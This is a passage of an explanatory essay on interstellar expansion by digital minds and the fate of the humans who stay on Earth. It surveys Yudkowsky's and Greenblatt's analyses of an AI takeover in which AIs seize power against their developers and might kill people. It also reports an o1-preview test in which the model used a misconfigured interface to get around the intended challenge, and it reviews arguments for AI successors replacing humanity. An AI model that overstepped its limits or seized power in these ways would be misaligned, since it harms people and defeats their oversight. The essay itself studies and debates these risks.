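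Bostrom's proposed remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making authority, which could be a democratic government or a dictatorship. It could tax or forbid minds that crowd out valued ways of living, and nobody could gain by breaking its rules. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) repeats the concern that without effective global coordination, evolutionary pressures might push development in bad directions that nobody could avoid. It adds that places that protect digital workers from exploitation could lose business to places that do not, so competition could harm digital inhabitants as well as biological ones.

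Fan-out does help with coordination, because a rule that every settlement must keep one planet for living people would have to pass through only two or three generations of probes. The planet would use less than a billionth of the settlement's starlight. Agreeing on the rule would be easiest before the first launch, while everyone concerned is still within a few light hours of each other.

Each settlement would have to protect its reserve locally, against inhabitants who might think a thousand times faster than the people living on the reserve. Outsiders could be a threat too. Nobody knows whether it is easier to defend a star or to capture one. If defence is much easier, a settlement can keep a reserve and ignore more ruthless neighbours. If attack is easier, it may have to match their spending on weapons, making it harder to leave a planet's worth of material unused.

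### Whether expansion would pay

All of this assumes that some civilisation chooses to expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, thinks that advanced civilisations probably would not. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading and using more resources, with a "city-state", which stays compact, perhaps around one star, and concentrates on doing more with what it has. He accuses many futurists of inconsistency because they explain human expansion by biology and expect posthumans to leave biology behind, yet assume that posthumans will keep expanding. A digital mind lacks biological reasons to expand, such as passing on genes or feeding a growing family.

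Ćirković adds that distance makes a civilisation less efficient, because messages take longer and pick up more noise. The delay would matter more to digital minds than to living people. For an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as we do, a message across a swarm at Mercury's distance takes four and a half subjective days, and one to Proxima takes 4,200 years. A city-state also wouldn't run out of power soon. Fusion in a star converts less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and he says the dead star's gravity holds at least ten times as much energy as fusion releases.

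His point about motives is a good argument against the claim that life simply fills every niche, but it is less persuasive as a prediction. Selection requires only copying with variation, not genes, and he himself describes digital societies as easy to copy. Minds that wanted more copies would become more common, whatever their reason for wanting them. A dead star might yield tens of times the energy of a living one, but the reachable universe has at least 10^18 more stars.

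Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the low returns and the risks of sending probes. He looks for the least dramatic explanation for the absence of visible aliens, which he calls "radical mundanity". He proposes that technology levels off well short of Dyson swarms, or that civilisations have no use for so much power. He cites the slowing of Moore's law and the fall in American energy use per person since 1979 as signs of levelling off. A civilisation might send out some probes, but little of value could come home except knowledge, and visiting thousands of similar stars would teach it less and less. The programme would end through boredom and through fear that self-replicating, intelligent probes might turn on their makers.

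The comparison leaves out settlers. For people or minds who intend to live at the destination, the trip can be worthwhile even if nothing is sent back. Corbet also says the weakest part of his explanation is its assumption that either there are enough civilisations to discourage further exploration or none of them is interested in self-replicating probes.

Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, makes the same objection to any theory that civilisations stay at home. Once a civilisation occupies a whole galaxy and has cheap self-replicating craft, it will spread farther if the inhabitants of any one of its 100 billion solar systems have even a mild preference for doing so. The objection is weaker for a city-state that never left its first star, because it assumes the civilisation has already spread through a galaxy. Even there, Armstrong and Sandberg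 doubt that every group would stay put. Some people already want to settle space for its own sake, some would go for religious reasons, and others would want to escape a government they disliked. A government worried about escapees might send probes ahead to every galaxy to stop them, and those galaxies could then remain empty under guard.

If most minds prefer to stay near home, the few who leave will have unusual reasons, and those reasons could determine who lives in the places they settle. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, would probably build computers, because the accessible universe could support about 10^58 digital lives but only 10^35 biological ones. A religious community that regards the human body as sacred would raise children instead, and if it reached a star first, it would keep that star for as long as it could defend it.

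## What would happen to the humans who stay

Remaining humans, the biological people who stay on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, would still have the Sun, but they would share it with any digital minds that also stayed. Those minds could far outnumber the ones that left. The launches would barely affect people at home. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fleet uses six hours of a complete Dyson swarm's output, so a swarm a thousandth of the size could power the whole launch in 250 days. At worst, this would dim the sunlight on Earth by about 0.1%, roughly as much as the Sun's output varies over its 11-year cycle. The danger to remaining humans is what digital minds might do with the Sun after the launches.

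| Outcome | What remaining humans have | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| They govern the expansion | The final say over the solar system and over what the probes carry | Digital minds that obey them, and institutions that still answer to people |
| They hold a protected share | Land, sunlight and income that nobody may take | A rule that stronger parties have lasting reasons to enforce |
| They live at others' discretion | Whatever others allow them, which may be a great deal | Goodwill or usefulness, either of which can end |
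| They are displaced | Nothing, because they die out or have to leave | Rivals that want the resources and do not care about people, or cannot afford to |

For centuries, life could feel the same to the humans who stay whether their share is protected or they live comfortably at others' discretion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might stay numerous and prosperous, and even keep formal authority, after losing any real influence over where civilisation is going. It rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls disempowerment permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A protected share therefore requires somebody who can act if the promise behind it is broken.

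### What Earth's sunlight costs

The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its own radius. Its share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. That is still 174,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity now uses.

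A complete swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block all sunlight from reaching the Earth. The Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would have to get rid of the energy they had used, which they would radiate as infrared light at about 360°C. If they used all their energy on the spot, the Earth would receive as much power as before. But plants cannot grow on infrared light, and the surface climate is hard to predict because the air would absorb much of the infrared high up.

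The Earth receives only a small fraction of the Sun's light, but leaving a gap for it would be awkward. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to avoid blocking any of the Earth's sunlight. About one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it, 30,000 times what the Earth receives. Collectors farther out could catch the light that missed the Earth. The gap would also have to move through the swarm to stay in line with the Earth, because collectors at that distance circle the Sun in 88 days and the Earth takes 365. Each collector could turn edge-on as it passed in front of the Earth. Alternatively, the swarm could block the sunlight and shine artificial light on the Earth.

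A civilisation that could build the swarm could manage any of these. If the settlers expect to use at least 10^20 stars, the sunlight that reaches the Earth is less than one part in 10^29 of their eventual energy supply.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) against the view that superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. As a fraction of the Sun's output, the sunlight that reaches the Earth is like $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. A superintelligence that left a gap in its swarm for that sunlight would have slightly less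 energy for everything else it wanted, so it would leave one only if it wanted something that the gap provided.

The argument holds only if at least one superintelligence wants all the light. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AIs to solve hard problems, and that training rewards persistence. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview in which the program the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured interface, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the answer. He adds that if a company built an easygoing AI, that company or a competitor would then build a more profitable one.

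The o1 case shows persistence at one assigned task, which is very different from seeking unlimited energy. The point about competitors is stronger, because a single AI that seeks unlimited energy is enough to build the swarm, unless the others stop it.

Yudkowsky also denies that people could reliably pay for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their land. Freedonia might gain more by taking the land and farming it better. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many owners found that a horse was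 no longer worth its feed.

Yudkowsky notes that 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts in all, would keep every living human body running. A superintelligence could easily spare that much power, but that alone does not seem to give it a reason to do so. The decisive question is whether it would want to keep humans alive at all.

### Slight concern, trade and law

Arnault does give money away, around $100 million according to commenters on Yudkowsky's essay, which is more than a million times the $77 in the example. The commenters also cite the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that a superintelligence might care about people a little. If it did, the small amount it would have to give up would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that a donor has many possible causes. One supporter imagines a superintelligence with a long line of obsolete AI ancestors, each with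 as good a claim to a planet as humanity has. Humanity's claim is unusual in that people already live on Earth and are asking only to keep what they have.

An AI that cared slightly about us might also act on that concern in ways we would hate, such as preserving brain scans, breeding contented pets, or filling computers with simulations of whatever it liked about us.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which assumes that AIs have already seized effectively all power against their developers' wishes. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose more from the delay than from the resources people used. At Ord's rate of loss, a month's delay would lose them about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Greenblatt estimates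 that preserving the Earth itself would take less than a billionth of all resources, and that keeping people only as uploads would take perhaps a trillionth.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Such a motive might fail if the AIs were very impatient, if they were racing one another too hard to spare anything, or if they never got round to acting on it. People could also die in the takeover itself. Overall, he expects about half of all living people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes these as low-effort notes on a speculative subject. A reader replied that the chance of even slight concern was no more than 10% to 15%. The estimates also leave out futures in which emulated people hold much of the power. Emulations would remember living on Earth and might have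 friends and family there, so they would probably be easier to persuade than a designed AI.

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping its makers alive, or other superintelligences that would judge its trustworthiness by how it had treated them. But nobody knows whether such beings exist or what they want. *epistle to the successor*, an essay addressed to a future AI, suggests a reason that does not depend on them. An AI that expects to learn much more than it now knows may later find a use for humans and their biosphere, and keeping them may take fewer resources than recreating them. This is a better reason to preserve a sample of humans than to preserve all 8 billion.

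The argument that law would protect people starts with the drawbacks of violence. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI that killed people for their raw materials would have to fight them, break rules that also protected other AIs, and live with a reputation as a predator, all for atoms it could get elsewhere. The reply in the same discussion is that an AI with a large enough lead in nanotechnology could kill everyone before anybody reacted. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one AI gets that far ahead. Law has more to offer people if power is spread among many, provided that people count as parties to the law and can use it. On the second condition, another commenter asks how a society could respect the property rights of dogs, since somebody would soon trick them out of everything they owned.

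*On eating the sun*, a LessWrong post, predicts that people will choose to dismantle the Sun even if humanity stays in charge. A commenter objects that under any roughly democratic system most people would want to live on Earth in their own bodies. The sunlight problem may therefore never arise if the remaining humans govern, so it is important to know how they could lose control without a takeover.

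### Living off capital

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, ordinary people soon lose their jobs to emulations, but they begin with nearly all the land, shares and machinery and can retire on the income. Suppose people own half of all capital, the value of capital doubles every month, and each month they spend 1% of what they own while everyone else reinvests everything. After two years, people would be 13 million times richer, but their share would have fallen from 50% to 44%. Their share could keep falling for a long time without making them feel poor.

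Not everyone who stays could live off capital, since the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that once the copying of digital workers has driven wages down to the cost of running one, that wage could be too low to keep a human alive. People with neither capital nor welfare payments would then starve, even though the economy was booming.

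Ownership also depends on other people honouring it. Hanson argues that emulations would rely on the same courts and contracts to deal with one another, so robbing the retired humans would put their own property at risk. This is a good reason for restraint in any given year. But his emulations think a thousand times faster than humans, so the legal system would have to last through a thousand years of their experience to keep humans secure for one calendar year. Hardly any human legal system has protected the same owners for that long.

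Beren Millidge considers the same hope in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He grants that humans could become rentiers who contribute almost nothing and live very well, and that this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. As his title indicates, he does not expect ownership to keep people in control. Owners can use their capital to buy a protected share for as long as the protection lasts, but they will find it hard to govern a company if they cannot follow what it is doing.

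### Institutions that stop needing people

Property may be only one of several protections that work because people are useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers; governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers; and ideas need human minds to spread them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Because this dependence has always existed, people can easily overlook how much it protects them.

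If AI takes over most work, workers lose their wages. The government then raises most of its revenue from AI companies and loses little by neglecting its citizens. Automated police and soldiers cannot refuse orders, and good enough surveillance lets a government stop protests before they start. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them grow richer. Some of the obvious fixes move the problem elsewhere. A basic income, for example, replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

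The humans who stay could lose control over decisions even if every AI does exactly as its owner asks. Firms that require humans to make decisions fall behind firms that let AIs decide, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say, and so live at others' discretion. The researchers compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions may flourish while they have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford to live and are displaced.

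Their account of the state draws on rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes that governments pass a tax on AI output before they lose their reason to care about their citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. Those two are better evidence for relative disempowerment, because their citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them, at least for half a century and with human officials, and it supports the advice to act early.

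*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is the most detailed published criticism of gradual scenarios. Jedlička thinks these scenarios treat technology as if it drove history by itself. All their feedback loops make matters worse, and none includes people who notice and push back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička expects strikes, political movements and quarrels between countries, some of which could reverse the trend. He also thinks fear of advanced AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

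People resist only if they see that they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not notice cultural losses, because culture forms the preferences by which they would judge the change. A population that AI companions and entertainment had slowly reshaped might be satisfied with the result. *Memetic Capture* also concedes that people can, in principle, recognise economic and political losses, so its argument answers only part of Jedlička's objection. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but to resist effectively they have to act while a strike or a tax revolt would still hurt somebody.

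*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the timing as less worrying, because a slow danger gives people time to understand it and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. It also says that refusing to hand decisions to AIs that share our aims could be a grave mistake. Both points depend on whose aims the AIs serve. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry or a company will not necessarily help citizens take power back from it. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people become less able to respond as the problem grows.

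A legal proposal in *How to Count AIs* (2026) would place AI agents inside human-owned corporations called A-corps. In response to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment, the paper argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere and that a human owner will not want the company's assets spent on an AI's private goals. It relies on politics for any further protection. The proposal would make formal ownership clear, but the owners would face the same difficulty as Hanson's retired humans.

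Settlement beyond the Earth would make all this harder to resist. Workers in a national economy can object while machines are replacing them, but a swarm or colony built by machines would never have had human workers. The humans who stayed could not threaten to withhold labour, taxes or military service from it, so any influence they had there would have to come from ownership, law or the settlers' own values.

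### Income, votes and children when minds can be copied

Even digital minds that wish people well would put pressure on human institutions, because treating them fairly could impoverish people. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for everyone whose job AI has taken. If a million digital minds qualified and their number doubled every month, they would match the 8 billion living humans after 13 months and outnumber them 2,000 to one after two years. If the budget stayed the same, an equal payment that began at $20,000 a year would fall below $10, which might be enough for a digital mind but not for a person.

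Giving out money according to how much each recipient benefits would not help humans either, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing from resources than any human could. A digital mind could be one because it is cheap to run, thinks fast, or can feel more intense pleasure.

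If each copy of a digital mind has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins the election and can then rewrite taxes and property law. Denying digital minds the vote would avoid this, but it would exclude beings who may think and feel as we do. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups. They endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

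Their solution is to ask which rules we would accept if humans could reproduce like software. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt, and most societies would limit births. They might require parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might require them to share one vote with their copies. Digital minds could then live under the same rules without facing discrimination. Giving a thousand new copies of one voter a thousandth of a vote each seems fair at first, but it would seem less fair after the copies had lived separate lives for a century, so the rule would need some way for them to become full citizens.

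*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument confuses individual claims with collective ones. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, yet their first reason for expecting them is that digital minds could become very numerous, which strengthens only a collective claim. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying would restrain a claim based on numbers, but a single mind with enormous needs or pleasures would still have a stronger claim than any human.

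Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is to divide resources unequally between super-beneficiaries and humans. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, the outcome would be about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wanted the greatest total wellbeing. They suggest that from an ordinary human standpoint it might still be more than 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so large. For scale, 0.01% of the Sun's output alone is about 220,000 times the sunlight that now reaches the Earth.

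The hard part is keeping the agreement once people are the weaker side. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and would design their successors to want the same. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the cases differ because a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, and might be able to add a respect for humans that did not conflict with the rest of its character. It is much less certain that such minds would still respect humans after many generations of redesign, and a protected share on Earth would depend on that respect.

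### The next billion years on Earth

No agreement with digital minds can keep the Earth habitable indefinitely. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years as helium builds up in its core. As the Earth warms, its rocks weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, until plants run short of it. In 1992 the geoscientists Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that the biosphere could last another 0.9 to 1.5 billion years. At around the same time, the oceans will begin to escape into space as water vapour. A billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, so the brightening Sun gives people who stay no urgent reason to leave.

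The humans who stay could also keep the Earth habitable for longer. In a billion years the Sun will be about 10% brighter, and a sunshade between it and the Earth could block the extra light. The shade would need an area of some tens of millions of square kilometres, which is enormous by present standards but less than a billionth of the area of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. Moving the Earth about 5% farther from the Sun would have the same effect. Neither would be enough in about 5 billion years, when the Sun begins to swell into a red giant. By then people would have to live much farther out or move to another star.

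Remaining humans with their own heavy industry could do all this without help. Those who had handed their industry over to digital minds, or given it up for a simpler life, would depend on somebody else's machines to build the shade and keep it in position. If an agreement guaranteed them only land and today's sunlight, their land would eventually become desert, so a lasting agreement would have to include shade and, in the end, transport.

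Humans who delayed emigrating would have less space to settle. At Ord's rate of loss, a billion years of delay would put nearly a fifth of the reachable volume out of range. Earlier settlers would probably own the rest, so late emigrants might have to go there as guests.

### Neighbours rather than governors

Even people who governed the whole solar system would soon be unable to enforce their wishes beyond it. Alpha Centauri, a little over four light years away, includes two Sun-like stars, the larger of which is about one and a half times as bright as the Sun. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would arrive in nearly nine years. If the probe found as much building material there as Mercury provides and worked as fast as Armstrong and Sandberg's machines, it would complete a swarm around the larger star within about 40 years of launch. The settlers would then have more power than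 everyone in the solar system combined.

A punitive fleet from Earth would arrive nearly nine years after it left, and its opponents could have seen it coming. Orders and appeals would also take years to arrive. The remaining humans could still advise the settlers, trade information with them and keep whatever respect the settlers had for the place they came from. But humans would have their real power to govern the expansion before launch, when they could decide what to put in the payload and whether to send it.

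Living beside the settlements could nevertheless work quite well. A civilisation with the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars would gain almost nothing by seizing the Sun as well, and the distance that stops people on Earth from correcting the settlers would also slow any interference from the settlers. The most likely source of trouble is that people on Earth could change their minds and launch their own probes. Settlers who feared a rival might let the Earth keep its sunlight but insist on controlling what it sends into space.

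## Whether a future of digital successors would be good

Settlers could fill almost every other star system with digital minds and still leave the Earth its sunlight. People tend to find this prospect either glorious or appalling, often because they base their judgment on only one of three questions: whether the successors would have experiences, whether their lives and aims would be valuable, and whether losing humanity would be bad even if the successors were conscious, happy and kind.

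A future of digital successors could be good in some ways and bad in others. The successors might treat humans fairly but not be conscious, or they might be conscious but live in misery or use whole galaxies for something pointless. Even if their lives would be happier than human lives, people might not want to be replaced by them, just as parents would refuse to swap their child for another couple's happier child. People can also welcome digital successors without wanting them to replace anyone.

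### Arguments for succession

Moravec argues in *Mind Children* that parents already pass on much of what they value through culture rather than genes. He expected machines to inherit the culture without the genes, and humans to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents. If we care about descendants because they carry on our knowledge and projects, a machine might do that as well as a great-grandchild. But parents die whether or not their children succeed, whereas a species doesn't have to die out, because it can go on having young members.

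The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful argument for ending the human species in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of ours, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. He then argues from the principle that we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so by sacrificing relatively little, even when our choice also determines who will be born.

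Shiller defends the principle with a case that most people find clear. It would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though many of the people who later suffered would never have been born if we had acted differently. Our choice does not make those people worse off, so the wrong must be that we chose a lower level of wellbeing over a higher one. Shiller argues that we would make the same choice if we could create much happier beings and declined to. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction once artificial lives are significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently.

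He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial children for company. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and says people may keep a right to have natural children.

Shiller answers several objections. If struggle and failure enrich a life, designers could give artificial people the right amount of both, which evolution is unlikely to have produced by chance. Enhancing humans instead would be difficult because their bodies are hard to repair, and enhanced humans would still need food and space. A world of identical happy machines would lack diversity, but artificial people could vary more than humans do, and a few small human communities could remain.

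That last concession matters more in space than on one crowded planet. At the efficiency Bostrom assumes, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 4 × 10^19 emulations, or 5 billion for every person now alive. Yet that sunlight is a negligible part of what the settlers would have. Someone who wants the future to go extremely well could therefore leave the Earth's share alone, unless they also want the largest possible total.

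Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, bases his case more on inevitability. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, and that they will not stop at the human level. He argued that the most intelligent beings will then gain resources and power over time. Sutton sees this as the latest stage in a history that runs from dust to stars, then to life, and now to designed beings. He thinks people should be proud of starting this stage and can choose to regard the machines as their offspring.

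His premises are equally consistent with a terrible successor, since a cruel or unconscious intelligence could also gain resources and power. The lack of a common authority is a political problem that people might partly solve. Even if they could not, and succession were inevitable, that would be a reason to prepare for it rather than to celebrate it.

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research company, sets a test that a successor could fail. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. He looks for consciousness and a capacity to keep growing and creating new kinds of value. His interview series explores "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", according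 to the episode page for The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*.

### Successors alongside people

The essay *Alignment and Succession*, first published on the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two things that a successor might take from humanity: control over the future, and our place as the beings whose experiences give the world its value. Shiller would give up both, while Faggella's definition requires humans to give up only control. A commenter on the essay reads Faggella as asking what kind of process should guide the future, without presupposing that AIs will take humanity's place.

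Others want digital minds as company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating them could give human lives more meaning. He draws on the idea of a collective afterlife, the human-like lives that continue after our own deaths. Samuel Scheffler, who introduced the term, asked people to imagine living to a normal age while knowing that everybody else would die 30 days later. Much of what they do, such as cancer research and scholarship, would then seem less worth doing. Artificial offspring could help to continue those projects, which is a reason to create them but not a reason to stop having children.

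In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett favors bringing AIs into the legal system even if their aims differ from ours. He expects them to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, so he sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than humans do. Like Shulman and Bostrom, who propose dividing resources between humans and digital minds, he proposes that the two share the future.

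### Partiality to humans

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. In his view, people value things from a human point of view, and their concerns need no justification from outside it. Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. If a human sided with the aliens because their reasoning was sound, he thought other humans could reasonably ask whose side that person was on.

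Peter Singer replied that people in wars and ethnic conflicts use the same question to silence anyone who doubts their group. Shiller likewise compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Williams had anticipated the comparison, arguing that racists usually supply further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, because a person's race does not sound like an adequate reason even to them. But people ordinarily give and accept "She's a human being" as a reason for helping someone.

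This shows that loyalty to humans is part of ordinary morality, but not that ordinary morality is right. Even loyalty we accept has limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own child, for example, but she may not steal from another child to provide for her own. Loyalty to humans could justify people in keeping a place for themselves, but not in claiming every galaxy or mistreating digital minds that can suffer.

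The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, we have reason to preserve it even if we could replace it with something rather better. This gives a reason for keeping humanity that doesn't depend on loyalty. *Alignment and Succession* makes a similar point with an example in which someone lists what he likes about a forest, and a "forest successionist" offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that do better on every item. If he accepted, he would lose whatever he had left off the list.

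A commenter answers that a plastic forest is a poor attempt at a better one. A better forest might have trees the size of redwoods that bear peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms for light, and no mosquitoes. The commenter would gladly swap some degraded woodland for this, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value. So both sides could agree to let digital civilisations flourish widely while humans continue somewhere.

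Partiality also weakens over time. Another commenter feels no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs, and expects neither to share today's values. Biological descendants might also become unfamiliar to us over the timescales of intergalactic travel.

People now alive can object to being killed or sterilised without relying on any of these arguments, because they have plans, families and rights. This is why Shiller insists that replacement be voluntary. But a voluntary process might never finish. If only one person in a thousand kept having children, about 8 million people would remain, and their children might also want children. Extinction would then require some pressure on the people who declined to be replaced, which Shiller rules out.

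Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, argues that pro-extinction views have gained influence in Silicon Valley and that loose use of the word "humanity" helps to hide them. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Someone who counts posthumans as part of humanity can describe terminal extinction as survival if posthumans remain. MacAskill (2025), for example, in *Better Futures*, a collection partly written with Fin Moorhouse, defines extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it. By that definition, it would not be extinction if flourishing AIs replaced all humans.

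The definition is meant for comparing the value of outcomes, and MacAskill separately recognises special obligations to people alive today. Torres's main moral complaint is harder to answer. It is that a few technologists could impose the change on billions of people who never agreed to it, and that the process would probably involve a great deal of harm. Shiller could accept the complaint and say that his own proposal avoids it. The dispute would then be about whether companies racing to build AI would leave anyone a real choice.

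### Whether successors would have experiences

Functionalists hold that minds depend on how a system is organised and what its parts do, whatever those parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this in 1995. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour stays the same, including everything you say about your experiences. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, your experience must have disappeared along the way.

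If replacing your neurons with silicon one by one ended your conscious experience, the experience would either vanish all at once or fade. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, then halfway through you would look at a bright red apple and sincerely report a vivid red while experiencing something much duller, even though your reasoning worked perfectly. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe and concluded that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

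The biological objection is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of a body whose cells must sustain themselves through metabolism, and Seth suspects that basic feelings arise from this process. In "The Mythology of Conscious AI" (2026), he adds that some neurons fire partly to clear metabolic waste. A perfect replacement might therefore need its own metabolism, in which case chips could not replace neurons as Chalmers's thought experiment requires.

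Seth also points out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really adds. So the dispute is partly about whether simulating experience would produce it or only model it, and no experiment has settled that.

Jaan Aru and Borjan Milinkovic take a middle position in "On biological and artificial consciousness", from late 2025. They accept that brains compute, but argue that this computation mixes discrete spikes with continuous chemical and electrical activity, and that nobody can cleanly separate the algorithm from the tissue that runs it. A conscious machine might therefore need a new kind of hardware rather than better software. Each settler's mind could then require far more energy than Bostrom assumed.

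The functionalist argument also makes a stronger case for consciousness in some successors than in others. Chalmers's reasoning fits emulations best, because they copy the organisation of a brain. A designed AI might be highly intelligent but organised quite differently, and functionalists disagree about which features it would need to be conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causes within a system, would deny that even a perfect emulation on an ordinary digital computer was conscious, but they might accept that a machine with brain-like circuits was.

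Researchers have begun to combine these theories. In January 2026, the research group Rethink Priorities released the first results from the Digital Consciousness Model, which weighs evidence about AI systems from several rival perspectives. In those results, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. This is little guide to machines built thousands of years from now, but it shows how unsettled the basic theory is.

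If digital successors were wrongly believed to be conscious, the result could be what Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence*, a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit. An observer might not notice the mistake. Language models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, whether or not they have any, so unconscious machines throughout a galaxy could still report that they were happy. Trade and science might also continue perfectly well without experience, so the settlers could carry on without ever discovering the error.

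### An expected-value calculation

One response to this uncertainty is to compare expected values. Suppose digital settlers would live 10^58 lives and biological settlers 10^35, as Bostrom estimated, and there is only a 10^-20 chance that digital lives matter morally. If each life that matters counts equally, the digital future has an expected value of 10^-20 × 10^58, or 10^38 lives, which is a thousand times the biological total. The digital future has the higher expected value unless the chance that digital lives matter is below 10^-23.

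The result depends on an extreme ratio, which other assumptions reduce.

| What the comparison assumes | Digital lives per biological life | Probability at which the two futures tie |
|---|---|---|
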